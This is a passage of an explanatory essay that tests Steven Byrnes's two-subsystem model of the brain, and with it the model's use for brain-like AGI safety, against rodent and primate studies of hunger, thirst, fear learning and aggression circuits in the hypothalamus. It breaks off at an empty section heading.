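# Objections to a Clean Division of the Brain into Learning and Steering Subsystems

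## What does the two-part picture of the brain claim, and what would count against it?

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, published a model that divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem in a series of posts in early 2022, which he revised in January 2026. In this model, the Learning Subsystem makes up more than nine-tenths of the human brain. It contributes nothing useful at the start of life and learns all its skills and knowledge. The Steering Subsystem is the rest of the brain and comes ready-made from the genome. It runs reflexes and sends out the rewards and other signals that determine what the Learning Subsystem learns.

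Byrnes wants the model to inform AI safety. He thinks engineers may one day build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, on the brain's principles. They would have to write its Steering Subsystem themselves, and what they wrote would shape what the machine came to want. The model's lessons for safety carry little weight unless it is roughly right about the brain, and many findings in neuroscience seem at first to contradict it.

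### The parts of the brain

Seven regions matter for the argument. All of them consist of neurons, cells that signal to one another across junctions called synapses. Most accounts attribute learning to the strengthening and weakening of synapses. Each region does more than the one job listed here.

| Region | One job it does | Place in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex, the folded outer sheet | Recognises objects from what the eyes send | Learning |
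| Hippocampus, a curled strip at the cortex's inner edge | Stores and recalls memories of events | Learning |
| Striatum, a mass beneath the cortex | Helps select which action goes ahead | Learning |
| Amygdala, a small cluster deep in each temple | Attaches fear to sounds or places that came before pain | Learning, for the most part |
| Cerebellum, at the back of the head | Times and smooths movements | Learning |
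| Hypothalamus, at the base of the brain | Sets off hunger and thirst | Steering |
| Brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord | Keeps breathing going | Steering |

Byrnes estimates that the cortex and striatum make up about 80% of human brain volume and the cerebellum about 10%. He defines cortex and striatum broadly, counting the hippocampus and part of the amygdala as cortex and another part of the amygdala as striatum. In 2024 he removed the thalamus and pallidum from the Learning Subsystem.

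### How the model works

In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (2026), the second post of the series, Byrnes defines the idea that everything else depends on. A region learns from scratch if its first outputs help the animal no more often than chance would and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. For programmers, he compares it to an artificial neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers called weights. With random weights the network's output is garbage, and training gradually makes it useful. For neuroscientists, he compares it to memory, since the ability to recall past events is useless to a newborn, who has none to recall. Byrnes proposes that the whole cortex, striatum and cerebellum, like the hippocampus, start out empty, however elaborate they may be as memory systems.

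In *Two subsystems* (2026), Byrnes likens the contents of the Steering Subsystem to "business logic", the part of a company's software that encodes particular rules, such as which extra form goes with a Californian tax filing. The brain's rules include raising goosebumps when cold and, when underfed, producing a feeling of hunger, starting to reward the cortex for getting food, and cutting back on growth and fertility. Some rules work without any learning. For example, mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, which usually means a diving bird, and it connects directly to a circuit that makes the mouse run. Byrnes expects direct wiring like this wherever a behaviour has to work from birth or a single failure is fatal.

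Other rules train the Learning Subsystem through supervisory signals, which are rewards, errors and any other signals that determine how a learning circuit changes. A squirrel's cortex and a human's may run similar learning algorithms, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to seek social standing because different things reward them. Byrnes calls a genetically specified source of reward or aversion an innate drive.

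Each subsystem also receives its own sensory input. Signals from the eyes reach the visual cortex and, separately, the superior colliculus in the brainstem. Taste signals reach a patch of cortex and a cluster of cells in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem. David Linden's book *The Accidental Mind* treats this duplication as a sign of clumsy design. Byrnes thinks his model requires it, because the visual cortex may or may not learn a pattern that corresponds to expanding dark shapes overhead. Even if it does, learning determines which neurons represent that pattern, so the genome can't specify in advance which ones to connect to the running-away circuit. The detector therefore has to be in tissue whose layout the genome does specify. For the same reason, the genome can't wire circuits directly to learned concepts such as debt, popularity or soy sauce.

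Yet people do have strong feelings about debt and popularity. Byrnes explains these feelings with a set of learned circuits he calls Thought Assessors, which he places mainly in the striatum and related structures. Each one receives signals from many cortical neurons and learns to predict one reaction of the Steering Subsystem, such as salivation, tears, or an overall judgment of good or bad.

Byrnes gives the example of someone biting into a new kind of cake. The person's cortex already has a rich model of the world, and some pattern of its activity represents "I am eating this cake". Before the bite, the Thought Assessors predict a mild reaction. Then taste signals reach the medulla, where innate circuits respond to sugar and fat with saliva, hormones and a strongly positive evaluation. Because the prediction was too low, the Steering Subsystem sends back a correction. The Thought Assessors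 then adjust their inputs from the cortical neurons that were active at that moment, strengthening those that help the prediction and weakening the rest. Afterward, just thinking about the cake leads the Thought Assessors to predict something good, and the Steering Subsystem can act on that prediction even when no cake is present.

The same loop produces planning. In Byrnes's account, a thought that gets a positive verdict persists, and one that gets a negative verdict is replaced by another. An idle memory of the cake feels slightly good, a workable plan to buy one feels better, and phoning the bakery feels better still, so the person's thinking moves towards getting it. The person now wants this cake, even though the genome contains nothing about it.

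Food is the easy case because everyone agrees that the brainstem responds to taste. In an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, Adam Marblestone considers a harder one, the shame of making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. The Steering Subsystem has no representation of "scientist" or "admire". Thought Assessors could connect those concepts to an innate reaction, as they did with the cake, but that reaction must first have occurred in some simpler social situation. Nobody has identified the circuit that would produce the innate reaction behind shame, as the medulla produces the reaction to cake. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised March 2025), Byrnes gives examples of how such circuits might work but doesn't claim that his account is complete or accurate.

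### Four claims that can fail separately

The model bundles together four claims, and evidence against one of them often leaves the others where they were.

- Claim 1: The cortex, striatum and cerebellum give no useful output until they have learned.
- Claim 2: The hypothalamus and brainstem contain little or no learning from scratch.
- Claim 3: All motivation comes ultimately from the Steering Subsystem.
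- Claim 4: The genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will hold a learned concept, so innate circuits can respond to concepts only through links that are themselves learned.

If some patch of cortex contained a working face detector before any exposure to faces, Claim 1 would be false of that patch, and the genome could wire the detector directly to an innate reaction. Claim 4 would still hold for concepts such as debt and soy sauce, which nobody thinks are present at birth. It requires only that much of the knowledge in the cortex is learned, a far weaker condition than Claim 1.

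Claim 4 could also be false even if Claim 1 is true. If learning reliably put the same concept in the same place in every brain, the genome could specify the concept by its location. A commenter on Byrnes's second post points out that the sensory and motor areas of cortex contain orderly maps, with a regular layout across species that diverged as much as 64 million years ago. Such a map might let an innate circuit find roughly the right region. But Byrnes's argument is about finding the precise neurons, and a region of visual cortex holds a great many patterns, so the maps narrow Claim 4 without refuting it.

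If the hypothalamus could learn from scratch, Claim 2 would be false, but the other three could still be true. Claim 3 would matter somewhat less, though. Motivation would still come from the hypothalamus, but the hypothalamus would be partly a product of experience, and nobody could work out what it motivates from the genome.

In the third post, Byrnes applies Claim 3 to all motivations, with "no exceptions". The abstract of the preprint version, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, is more guarded. It traces all human desires "directly or indirectly" to a reward function "centered around" the hypothalamus and brainstem, which leaves room for parts of that function elsewhere.

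*New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), which announces the revision, collects Byrnes's arguments for the claim. One concerns MuZero, a program that learns to play games from reward. If its reward were always zero, it would make random moves forever and never start fighting for justice. Another draws on Hume. A cortex that only learns to predict its senses acquires facts about what is, and no number of such facts yields an "ought". Both arguments support the need for some source of value, but neither shows where in the brain it is. For the location, Byrnes relies on rodents, in which researchers have found small groups of hypothalamic cells that drive aggression and others that drive parenting and sociability. He expects the same in humans.

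Curiosity shows how hard it is to make Claim 3 precise. A reader asked whether a curiosity drive might arise from the way the cortex and its neighbours are organised, with no special contribution from the brainstem or hypothalamus. Byrnes replied that signals from the cortex certainly feed into the calculation of reward in the brainstem. He conceded that when the important part of a circuit is a connection between the two sides, it is "a little bit arbitrary" which side the circuit is assigned to, though in the cases he had seen it made more sense to assign it to the brainstem and hypothalamus. If so, Claim 3 is partly a claim about where to draw the line between the two subsystems.

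### What learning from scratch does not mean

Byrnes distinguishes learning from scratch from the blank slate, the old idea that the mind begins without any innate character. A region that learns from scratch can have innate rules for changing its synapses and for turning what it has stored into output, an elaborate innate wiring plan, and innate settings such as how fast each area learns. He writes that the cortex would still learn from scratch even if it had 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts, though he does not think it does.

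Byrnes is not taking the side of nurture against nature. He holds that part of the brain does not learn from scratch, and that this part is responsible for whatever useful behaviour an untaught newborn shows. Nor does what an animal learns have to come from its surroundings. He imagines a bird with an innate standard for what a good song sounds like but no innate knowledge of how to produce one. The bird sings, compares the result with the standard, adjusts, and eventually sings the song typical of its species. Most people would rightly call that song innate, although a learning algorithm produced every movement of it.

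Plasticity causes the most trouble. Neuroscientists use the word for any lasting change that experience triggers in neurons or their connections, and they find it almost everywhere in the brain, including the hypothalamus and brainstem. If plasticity were the same as learning from scratch, these findings would already refute Claim 2.

### The count of fights won

Byrnes defends Claim 2 by distinguishing learning from the changes in variables that occur in nearly every running program. A video game keeps track of the player's health and possessions, for example, but nobody says it has learned to play as a result. He calls the brain's equivalents "idiosyncratic mutable variables", meaning one or a few innate adjustable quantities in a hardwired circuit.

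Byrnes's standard example is a connection that strengthens when an animal wins a fight, so that it acts as a running count of victories. The stronger the connection, the more aggressive the animal becomes. His table lists the animal as a rat, but the study he cites, by Stagkourakis and colleagues in 2020, concerns a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus. In his second example, rats that repeatedly run dangerously short of salt develop a permanently higher appetite for it. In his third, the superior colliculus keeps its maps of sight, sound and eye movement aligned, and corrects them when an animal wears prism glasses. Byrnes guesses that the colliculus might need about eight adjustable numbers for this, but says he does not know the details.

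He gives two criteria for telling a learning-from-scratch algorithm from a mutable variable. The first is how many quantities incoming data can set, which is hundreds, thousands or millions in a learning-from-scratch algorithm and as few as one in a mutable variable. The second is whether a larger version would work better after training. A larger neural network generally would, but it is hard to say what a larger version of a variable that counts fights would be. The same synaptic mechanism can serve either purpose, so finding the molecular machinery of memory in the hypothalamus does not show which of the two is there.

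### Can any finding count against the model?

Byrnes allows that the two categories shade into each other in principle, but reports that every case of plasticity he meets in practice clearly belongs to one or the other. This is weak evidence, because he already holds the hypothesis and his criteria leave him some freedom in sorting cases. Nobody can enlarge a rat's hypothalamus and train it again, so the question about scale remains a thought experiment. Counting the stored quantities is also hard, because ten thousand synapses that all strengthen together after a victory store a single number. A determined defender could classify any learning in the hypothalamus as a change in mutable variables.

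Three questions that experimenters can answer make the distinction firmer.

1. How many quantities change independently of one another?
2. Can the region form new associations with arbitrary cues, such as a tone or a flashing light that meant nothing to the animal's ancestors?
3. Does the region itself store the change, or does it receive the result of a change made elsewhere?

A finding counts fully against Claim 2 only if many quantities change, arbitrary cues can drive the change, and the hypothalamus or brainstem stores it. The hypothalamus stores the count of fights, but this is a single quantity with a fixed trigger, so it does not count against Claim 2. The maps in the colliculus have several quantities, but the same kind of error, a gaze that misses its target, always drives their correction, so they do not meet all three conditions either.

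Where the learning is stored matters most when a result seems to contradict the model. Suppose neurons in a rat's hypothalamus come to fire at a tone that regularly precedes food, and would have done the same for any other tone, smell or place. The model predicts such firing, because Thought Assessors in the striatum send their learned predictions down to the hypothalamus. But learning from scratch in the hypothalamus could also produce it, and recordings alone cannot distinguish the two explanations. An experimenter would have to block plasticity in the hypothalamus and leave the striatum working. If the rat still learned about the tone, the change would be elsewhere and the result would not count against Claim 2. If the rat failed to learn, and the blockade had not simply silenced the cells, the result would be a real counterexample to Claim 2.

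Claim 1 is also hard to refute. When a newborn does something clever, Byrnes asks whether the experiment is sound, whether the infant could already have learned the behaviour, and which part of the brain produced it. All three questions are reasonable. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns really imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue. A three-month-old has had about four million waking seconds in which to learn, and learning can begin in the womb. A repeatable experiment would answer all three questions if it showed a useful behaviour that an animal had no opportunity to learn, and if silencing the cortex, striatum or cerebellum abolished that behaviour while the brainstem went on working.

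A deeper worry is what "starting out" means in tissue that grows. The commenter who raised the cortical maps asked whether a brain counts as initialised when the first synapses form, when the surplus ones have gone, at birth, or "after college graduation?" Byrnes answered by asking whether a program that did what the cortex does, for the same reasons, would look like a learning-from-scratch algorithm. The commenter replied that an innate learning rule could set every weight to the value that suits an adult brain in its first step, which would satisfy the letter of the definition although the system had learned nothing. Byrnes's table would exclude this case because it counts only quantities that change in response to input data, and this rule would use no data. The count of quantities therefore protects Claim 1 as well as Claim 2.

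Byrnes also expects exceptions. He would not be surprised to find "some little nucleus somewhere" in the cortex or striatum that produces a useful behaviour without learning it, and he names the olfactory bulb, the first relay for smell, as a part of the embryonic cortex that may not belong with the rest. He does not say how many exceptions the picture can allow. A small innate circuit for sniffing would change little, but one just as small that supplied a motive of its own would count against Claim 3 as well as Claim 1.

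### Who holds the view and who rejects it

Most neuroscientists have never taken a position on which parts of the brain learn from scratch, and Byrnes writes that few have even asked the question. One veteran told him that it was too reminiscent of the nature-nurture debate of the 1990s. The following line-up is largely Byrnes's own, and he calls it a caricature.

Byrnes counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly, who models the mind as networks of simple learning units, among the likely supporters. In an interview, O'Reilly endorsed the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes considers *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology* (2017) the closest match. In it, George Ellis and Mark Solms divide the brain into "hard-wired" and "soft-wired" domains along nearly the same border. Jeff Hawkins's *A Thousand Brains* presents a similar picture in the older vocabulary of an "old brain"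 and a "new brain", and Byrnes credits Hawkins as an influence. The two disagree about Claim 3. Hawkins writes that the neocortex, the six-layered bulk of the cortex, has no goals or values of its own, and then describes a neocortical "we" that hopes for a better future and has to struggle against the old brain. Byrnes thinks the second statement contradicts the first.

Marblestone gives the fullest outside endorsement. In 2016 he proposed that evolution built many specific training signals into the brain, and he sees Byrnes's model as a development of that idea. In his version of Claim 2, the Steering Subsystem has some plasticity throughout life, but far less than the cortex. As evidence he cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types lies in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this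 if the genome's detailed instructions are concentrated there, but a region with many cell types can still learn. Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

Byrnes places evolved modularity on the other side. This tradition holds that natural selection gave the mind, including the cortex, specialised innate mechanisms. He names Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, along with Joshua Tenenbaum, who models thought as a kind of probabilistic program. Others describe evolution as a form of pretraining. They think the cortex resembles a neural network that has had one round of training before birth, so it can do useful things immediately and experience only refines it. Both groups deny Claim 1.

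Byrnes treats a third body of work as opposed to the two-part picture by default. He cites two papers from 2019, Tony Zador's critique of pure learning and a survey of deep learning and neuroscience by Blake Richards and 31 co-authors. Both discuss learning and innateness for the brain as a whole, and according to Byrnes neither considers that the cortex and brainstem might differ radically in how much they learn and how much is innate.

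## Does the hypothalamus learn?

Some neurons in the hypothalamus respond to cues whose meaning an animal must have learned, which appears to contradict Claim 2. The best-studied examples are the AgRP neurons, a small group of cells at the base of the hypothalamus named after a peptide they release. They become more active when an animal goes without food. When researchers activate them in a mouse that has recently eaten, the mouse looks for food and eats as if it had been fasting. In Byrnes's terms, they serve an innate drive, because the genome builds them to detect a shortage of energy and produce hunger.

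### Hunger neurons and food cues

AgRP neurons quieten within seconds when a hungry mouse detects food, before it has taken a bite. A simple detector of energy shortage would quieten slowly, as the meal reached the blood. Petrovich (2018) notes in *Lateral Hypothalamus as a Motivation-Cognition Interface in the Control of Feeding Behavior* that AgRP activity climbs again if experimenters take the food away in the middle of a meal, while neighbouring cells that suppress appetite do the opposite. Signals with no natural connection to food also quieten AgRP neurons once a mouse has learned that they precede a meal.

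Berrios and colleagues (2021) traced the route that carries this information. Excitatory neurons in the lateral hypothalamus activate inhibitory neurons in the dorsomedial hypothalamus, which then suppress the AgRP neurons. When the researchers interfered with this route, food cues had less effect on AgRP neurons, and mice became much worse at learning a task in which a cue signalled that they could get food. They learned an identical task for water normally. Consistent with this route, *Lateral hypothalamus and eating* (Cheon, Park and colleagues, 2025), a review of the region's cell types, reports that mice eat less when researchers activate the excitatory cells that connect the lateral to the dorsomedial hypothalamus.

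Arbitrary cues can therefore change what AgRP neurons do, but this doesn't show that the hypothalamus stores the association. The known route to these neurons starts in the lateral hypothalamus, which receives signals from the prefrontal cortex, the hippocampus, the amygdala and the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum. Any of these four regions could store the association and signal it to the hypothalamus, as Byrnes's model predicts.

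The fall in AgRP activity can also act as a supervisory signal. In *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice* (2023), Reed, Reichenbach and colleagues put mice in a box with a distinctive shape, floor and smell for half an hour on each of three days. Mice that were hungry during training and found breakfast cereal in the box later ate more there than in another familiar box, even when full. Mice that were full during training did not.

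The researchers then imitated hunger in well-fed mice by stimulating AgRP neurons with light, and switched the light off ten minutes after the mice entered the box. These mice also ate more there later, although the box had contained no food during training. Silencing the neurons in fasted mice, again without food, had the same effect. Activating them with a drug that acts throughout the session did not. The learning depended on a drop in activity while the mouse was in the box. These experiments give no evidence that AgRP neurons stored which box it was, so their role in the learning is the one Byrnes gives to the Steering Subsystem.

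Failing to find food has the opposite effect on these neurons. Walker, Lowenstein and colleagues recorded AgRP neurons in mice through a 14-hour fast that began when the lights went out, when mice usually eat most (*A hypothalamic circuit for anticipating future changes in energy balance*, a 2025 preprint from Harvard Medical School). Activity rose within an hour and reached its full level after about two. A shortage of energy probably did not cause the rise, because one hour of fasting had not significantly changed the blood levels of three hormones that signal energy stores.

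To find out what caused the rise, the researchers trained mice to get all their food by poking their noses into a device that released a small pellet each time. When the pellets stopped, the mice poked at a high rate at first, then gave up over the next few hours. AgRP activity rose as the poking declined, and it jumped after individual pokes that brought no food.

Much of this signal comes from another part of the hypothalamus, the paraventricular nucleus, where some neurons express a gene called *Sim2* and excite AgRP neurons directly. When Walker and colleagues silenced the *Sim2* neurons, AgRP activity rose almost two hours later than usual. Early in the fast, the *Sim2* neurons became more active after a poke that brought no food, but later in the night they became active before the poke. The researchers speculate that this later response reflects a prediction that no food will come.

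A response that shifts from an outcome to the event before it is a common sign of learning, and here it appears in hypothalamic cells. But Walker and colleagues did not identify what drives the *Sim2* neurons, which they describe as conveying "cognitively-processed contextual information." The recordings would look the same if the cortex and striatum learned that poking no longer worked and their output reached the *Sim2* neurons.

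### Synapses that fasting strengthens

Fasting does leave lasting changes in the hypothalamus itself. Grzelka and colleagues (2023) studied the synapses through which paraventricular neurons excite AgRP neurons. This is largely the same input that Walker and colleagues studied, since about 81% of *Sim2* neurons also carry the marker that Grzelka's team used. Weight loss strengthened the synapses, and the change lasted. Silencing the paraventricular cells prevented the strengthening, and the mice regained less of the weight they had lost. Brief artificial stimulation of the pathway was enough to strengthen the synapses for a long time and make mice gain weight.

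Other connections in the hunger circuit behave similarly. In brain slices, the hunger hormone ghrelin strengthens the excitatory input to AgRP neurons. The input stays stronger for hours after researchers wash the ghrelin away, until the satiety hormone leptin reverses the change. *The Role of Ghrelin in Regulating Synaptic Function and Plasticity of Feeding-Associated Circuits* calls this "a memory of the energy status". AgRP neurons also weaken the excitatory input to neighbouring cells that suppress appetite. In *AgRP neurons trigger long-term potentiation and facilitate food seeking*, stimulating AgRP neurons reduced that input to 74% of its starting level in fed mice and to 47% in mice fasted for a day.

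The hypothalamus stores these changes, and they affect behaviour. But hunger always triggers them, regardless of which tones, smells or places the animal encountered while hungry. As far as the experiments show, the synapses of each type change together. The changes reflect how long or how severely the animal has been short of food, so they are idiosyncratic mutable variables, like the count of fights won.

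One result leaves more room for doubt. In *NPY-mediated synaptic plasticity in the extended amygdala prioritizes feeding during starvation*, Dodt, Widdershooven and colleagues (2024) examined connections from AgRP neurons to the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a region just outside the hypothalamus that affects both feeding and anxiety. They found working connections in 7 of 156 randomly chosen cells (about 4.5%) in fed mice and in 20 of 167 (about 12%) after an overnight fast. Input from the central amygdala, which suppresses feeding, weakened during the fast.

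If hunger simply opens a fixed set of dormant connections, the change is a single quantity, but the circuit could store far more if an animal's experience determined which cells gained a connection. Dodt and colleagues sampled different cells in different mice, so their recordings can't distinguish these possibilities. Their finding that the changes depend on a single peptide, neuropeptide Y, favours the simpler one.

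### Thirst and satiety

A response that comes before a change in the body does not have to be learned. Zimmerman and colleagues (2016) recorded thirst neurons in the subfornical organ, a small structure close to the hypothalamus that samples the blood. The neurons' activity falls within about a minute after a mouse starts drinking, long before the water dilutes its blood, and rises when the mouse eats, before the food makes its blood more concentrated. Signals from the mouth produce the early response. Evolution could have made this response innate, because water has always reached the mouth before the blood.

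Other cells respond to learned cues. Mandelblat-Cerf and colleagues (2017) studied hypothalamic neurons that release vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water. In thirsty mice, the activity of these neurons fell within seconds of a cue that predicted water, before the mice drank. In hungry mice, it rose only after they began to eat. The response to eating may not depend on learning. The response to the water cue must, but the recordings don't show where that learning takes place.

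The dorsomedial satiety neurons that suppress AgRP neurons become strongly active when food appears at the end of a fast, but Walker and colleagues found no change in them during the first six hours without food. The *Sim2* neurons fall quiet when food appears and become active when it is missing. Signals that food is present therefore probably reach the AgRP neurons through both groups, while early signals that it is absent arrive mainly through the *Sim2* neurons. A circuit with innate inputs for both the presence and absence of food can respond flexibly to an animal's experience without storing any of that experience itself.

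### Learning about fear in the lateral hypothalamus

The lateral hypothalamus provides stronger evidence against Claim 2. Researchers long regarded it as a feeding centre because damage to it makes rats stop eating, and rats will press a lever to stimulate it electrically. It contains many neurons that release GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter.

Sharpe, Marchant and colleagues (2017), in *Lateral Hypothalamic GABAergic Neurons Encode Reward Predictions...*, silenced these GABA neurons in rats only while a cue was on, just before food arrived. The rats still ate the food, but they learned less about the cue and went to the food port less often when it came on. They also went less often in a later test without silencing. Rats that had already learned about the cue also stopped going to the port in response to it when the neurons were silenced.

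Four years later the laboratory tested whether the same neurons take part in learning about danger (Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues, 2021, *Past experience shapes the neural circuits recruited for future learning*). The researchers used a virus to deliver a light-sensitive protein to rats' GABA neurons. Green light from an implanted optical fibre silenced those neurons for as long as it shone. Control rats had the same surgery and light but lacked the protein. Rats freeze when afraid, so the researchers measured how long each rat stayed motionless.

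The first experiment used eight rats with no earlier training, four of which had the silencing protein. Each rat heard a ten-second tone three times, and a mild foot shock came one second after each tone ended. Light silenced the neurons only around the tone. Both groups learned to freeze at the tone, and they froze equally the next day, when there was no shock or silencing.

In the second experiment, 13 rats first learned that a tone predicted a sucrose pellet. The researchers then paired a light with a shock and silenced the GABA neurons during the light. This time silencing had a large effect. The seven rats with the silencing protein were slower to freeze than the six controls. They also froze less in a later test without silencing, so the silencing had impaired their learning, not just their movement during training.

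Reward training does more than teach rats about rewards. It also changes other things, such as how much they are handled and how long they spend in the chamber. A third experiment controlled for these changes with 24 rats in four groups of six. Half the rats learned in one chamber that a light came before sucrose, while the other half saw the same light but got no sucrose. All the rats then received tone and shock pairings in a second chamber with a different floor, wallpaper and smell. Among reward-trained rats, those with silenced neurons later froze less at the tone than their controls (p = 0.033). Among untrained rats, silencing made no detectable difference (p = 0.594).

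The groups were small, and the first experiment found no effect with only four rats per group. The third experiment repeats that finding with slightly larger groups, but its statistics are weaker than they look. It tested whether silencing affected reward-trained and untrained rats differently, using data from the end of fear training. The reported p value was 0.031, but the accompanying F statistic corresponds to about 0.06 in the usual two-sided test. The untrained rats also got no sucrose during these sessions, so the design can't separate the effect of learning that a cue predicts reward from the effect of receiving rewards.

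The researchers also tested learning that involved no food or shock. Over seven days, twenty rats learned that one sound predicted sucrose and another predicted nothing. The researchers then played a new sound before each of these, and in eight of the rats they used light to silence the GABA neurons during the new sound that preceded the sucrose sound. Those rats learned the connection between the two sounds better than the controls did. *The effect of stress and reward on encoding future fear memories* (DiFazio, Fanselow and Sharpe, 2021) reports that silencing had the same effect in rats that learned to connect two sounds before either was linked with food. The GABA neurons therefore seem to favour learning about cues that predict food or pain, at the expense of learning about neutral ones.

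### Does it store the memory or supervise the learning?

Sharpe and her co-authors argue that the lateral hypothalamus learns as well as driving an animal towards food. Rats whose lateral hypothalamus neurons are silenced during a food cue still eat the food, so missing the reward can't explain their poor learning. The impairment persists when the neurons are working again. A general loss of attention is an unlikely cause because silencing the neurons improves learning about neutral sounds. DiFazio and colleagues add that silencing the basolateral amygdala, the usual centre of fear learning, weakens learning about food and shock but doesn't affect learning about neutral cues. They conclude that the hypothalamus contributes something the amygdala doesn't.

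These arguments show that the lateral hypothalamus is necessary for normal learning, but it could be necessary because it supplies a teaching signal to another region that learns. The same GABA neurons send signals about expected reward to the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region whose dopamine neurons influence learning in the striatum. Silencing the GABA neurons could deprive the striatum of a supervisory signal, so the rat would learn less and still know less the next day. Hoang and Sharpe (2021) similarly describe the lateral hypothalamus as biasing learning in the dopamine system towards cues that predict rewards. Trained rats also ignore a cue when the neurons are silenced, but this would happen whether the neurons store what the rat learned or only relay it.

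Recordings don't settle the question either. *Rewarding-unrewarding prediction signals under a bivalent context in the primate lateral hypothalamus* showed that neurons in the monkey lateral hypothalamus carry predictions of reward, but those predictions could originate elsewhere in the brain. It is also somewhat uncertain which cells Sharpe's team silenced. Petrovich points out that some neurons that release orexin, a peptide involved in wakefulness and motivation, contain the genetic marker the team used to target GABA neurons. If the light silenced these neurons too, part of the effect could come from a change in the rats' arousal.

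Still, reward training had changed the rats' brains so that their GABA neurons became necessary for fear learning. That change could be simple. DiFazio and colleagues suggest that reward learning primes a pathway from the basolateral amygdala to the lateral hypothalamus, which then helps set how much the animal learns about a threat. In that case, the amygdala could still hold the association between tone and shock, and reward training would have changed only the strength of this pathway.

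A later result from the same laboratory makes this explanation less likely. *Positive experience shifts the fear circuit away from the basolateral amygdala* (Abiero, DiFazio and colleagues, 2024), a conference abstract, confirmed that untrained rats need the basolateral amygdala to form a fear memory, but found that rats with a recent positive experience do not. If the amygdala is no longer necessary, the hypothalamus can't merely be relaying a memory held there. It might store the memory itself, or work with some other part of the cortex or striatum. The abstract reports no test to distinguish these possibilities.

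In a conference abstract, *Lesions of the lateral hypothalamus reduce contextual fear renewal in rats*, another group (Merlin, Bingul and colleagues, 2024) found that rats with damage to the region still learned to fear a tone. This agrees with Sharpe's result in untrained rats. However, the damage reduced the later return of fear that normally follows a change of surroundings, which suggests that the region helps determine when an old fear comes back, even without special reward training.

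Denis Burdakov, a neuroscientist at ETH Zurich, argues more broadly that the hypothalamus plays a primary role in learning. He says it affects memory in ways beyond making an animal more awake or motivated, because two transmitters produced only in the hypothalamus, orexin and melanin-concentrating hormone, change the strength of synapses in isolated brain slices, where there is no attention or motivation to alter. In his view, hypothalamic signals directly control whether synapses elsewhere update, perhaps by setting a threshold or marking which changes to keep. He leaves open whether they affect only certain kinds of learning or act as a general signal.

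If Burdakov is right, Byrnes's model gains support, because a chemical that leaves the hypothalamus and controls when synapses in other regions change is a supervisory signal. "Primary" here means that the hypothalamus causes the change directly. It doesn't mean that the hypothalamus stores the resulting memory, and Claim 2 concerns only where that memory is stored.

The 2021 results challenge the idea of "sharp boundaries between the neural systems involved in different forms of learning", according to *Hot Off the Press* (2021), a bulletin of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA). Those boundaries separate reward learning from fear learning, whereas Byrnes's separates circuits that learn from circuits that supervise them. A supervising circuit that began to supervise a new kind of learning after reward training would still be on the supervising side.

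### Recognising males and females

Experience seems to sharpen animals' innate social categories. Remedios and colleagues (2017) recorded neurons in the ventrolateral part of the ventromedial hypothalamus, which controls attack and mating in male mice. In experienced males, one set of cells responded to males and a largely different set responded to females. In inexperienced males the two sets overlapped, and they separated gradually as the mice gained social and sexual experience. Thirty minutes of sexual experience with a female was enough to separate them and to make the mouse attack another male the next day. Mice that could investigate others but not mount or attack them showed no separation.

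This is harder to describe as one changing number, because the pattern changes across a whole population of cells. But if mating released a chemical that strengthened inhibition between two innately different groups of cells, that one change would separate the patterns without any cell learning what a female smells like. The categories also matter to every mouse's reproduction, so the experiment doesn't show that these cells can acquire a category with no evolutionary history. The new pattern might also come from the amygdala, which supplies much of this region's information about smell.

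The location of the winner effect is clearer. Stagkourakis and colleagues (2020), whom Byrnes cites for his count of fights won, found that repeated victories strengthen synapses from a region at the border of the amygdala and hippocampus onto neurons in the same part of the hypothalamus. Artificially strengthening these synapses increased the effect of winning on later aggression, and weakening them reduced it. About a quarter of the mice never became more aggressive with training. These mice had less testosterone, and their synapses did not strengthen, but giving them extra testosterone produced both the strengthening and the increased aggression.

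These experiments are strong evidence that the hypothalamus stores the change, but they don't show that it stores more than a general readiness to fight. A mouse that became aggressive only towards the kind of opponent it had beaten, or only after a tone that had preceded its victories, would show richer learning. If selective strengthening of these same synapses explained that behaviour, the standard example of a mutable variable would become a counterexample to Claim 2.

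### The Dead Sea salt experiment

An innate circuit can make a learned cue attractive without any new learning in the hypothalamus. Robinson and Berridge (2013) showed rats two levers, each with its own sound. One appeared before a squirt of sugar solution into the mouth, and the other before a squirt of solution far saltier than seawater. The rats approached the sugar lever and backed away from the salt lever, because they had only ever found the salt disgusting.

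The researchers then gave the rats drugs that made them short of sodium, a state they had never experienced. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it and nibbled it, although they had not tasted salt in their new state and received none during the test. If their brains had stored only that the lever was bad, they would have avoided it until they tasted the salt again and found that they liked it.

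Byrnes interprets the experiment as cooperation between the two subsystems. The rat's Learning Subsystem had learned that the lever predicts the taste of salt, and a Thought Assessor sent that specific prediction to the hypothalamus and brainstem. Innate circuits there combine the prediction with the body's current sodium level. The prediction was therefore aversive when the rat had plenty of sodium, and it became attractive without any new learning when the rat was short of sodium.

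The experiment is good evidence that the brain stores more than a single value for each cue, and that bodily need can change the value immediately. It fits Claim 4 well, since the genome contains nothing about levers. It is weaker evidence for Claim 2. The rats must have stored the link between lever and salt somewhere, and their behaviour alone doesn't rule out the hypothalamus. The cortex might instead predict the salt, receive information about the sodium shortage, and work out the new value itself. Even then, something must make the sodium shortage matter to the rat, and Byrnes would place that source in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

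Repeated salt shortages cause a lasting rise in salt appetite, which Byrnes lists as a mutable variable. This does not count against Claim 2 either, because the rise has a fixed trigger and can be described by a single quantity.

### How much damage to Claim 2?

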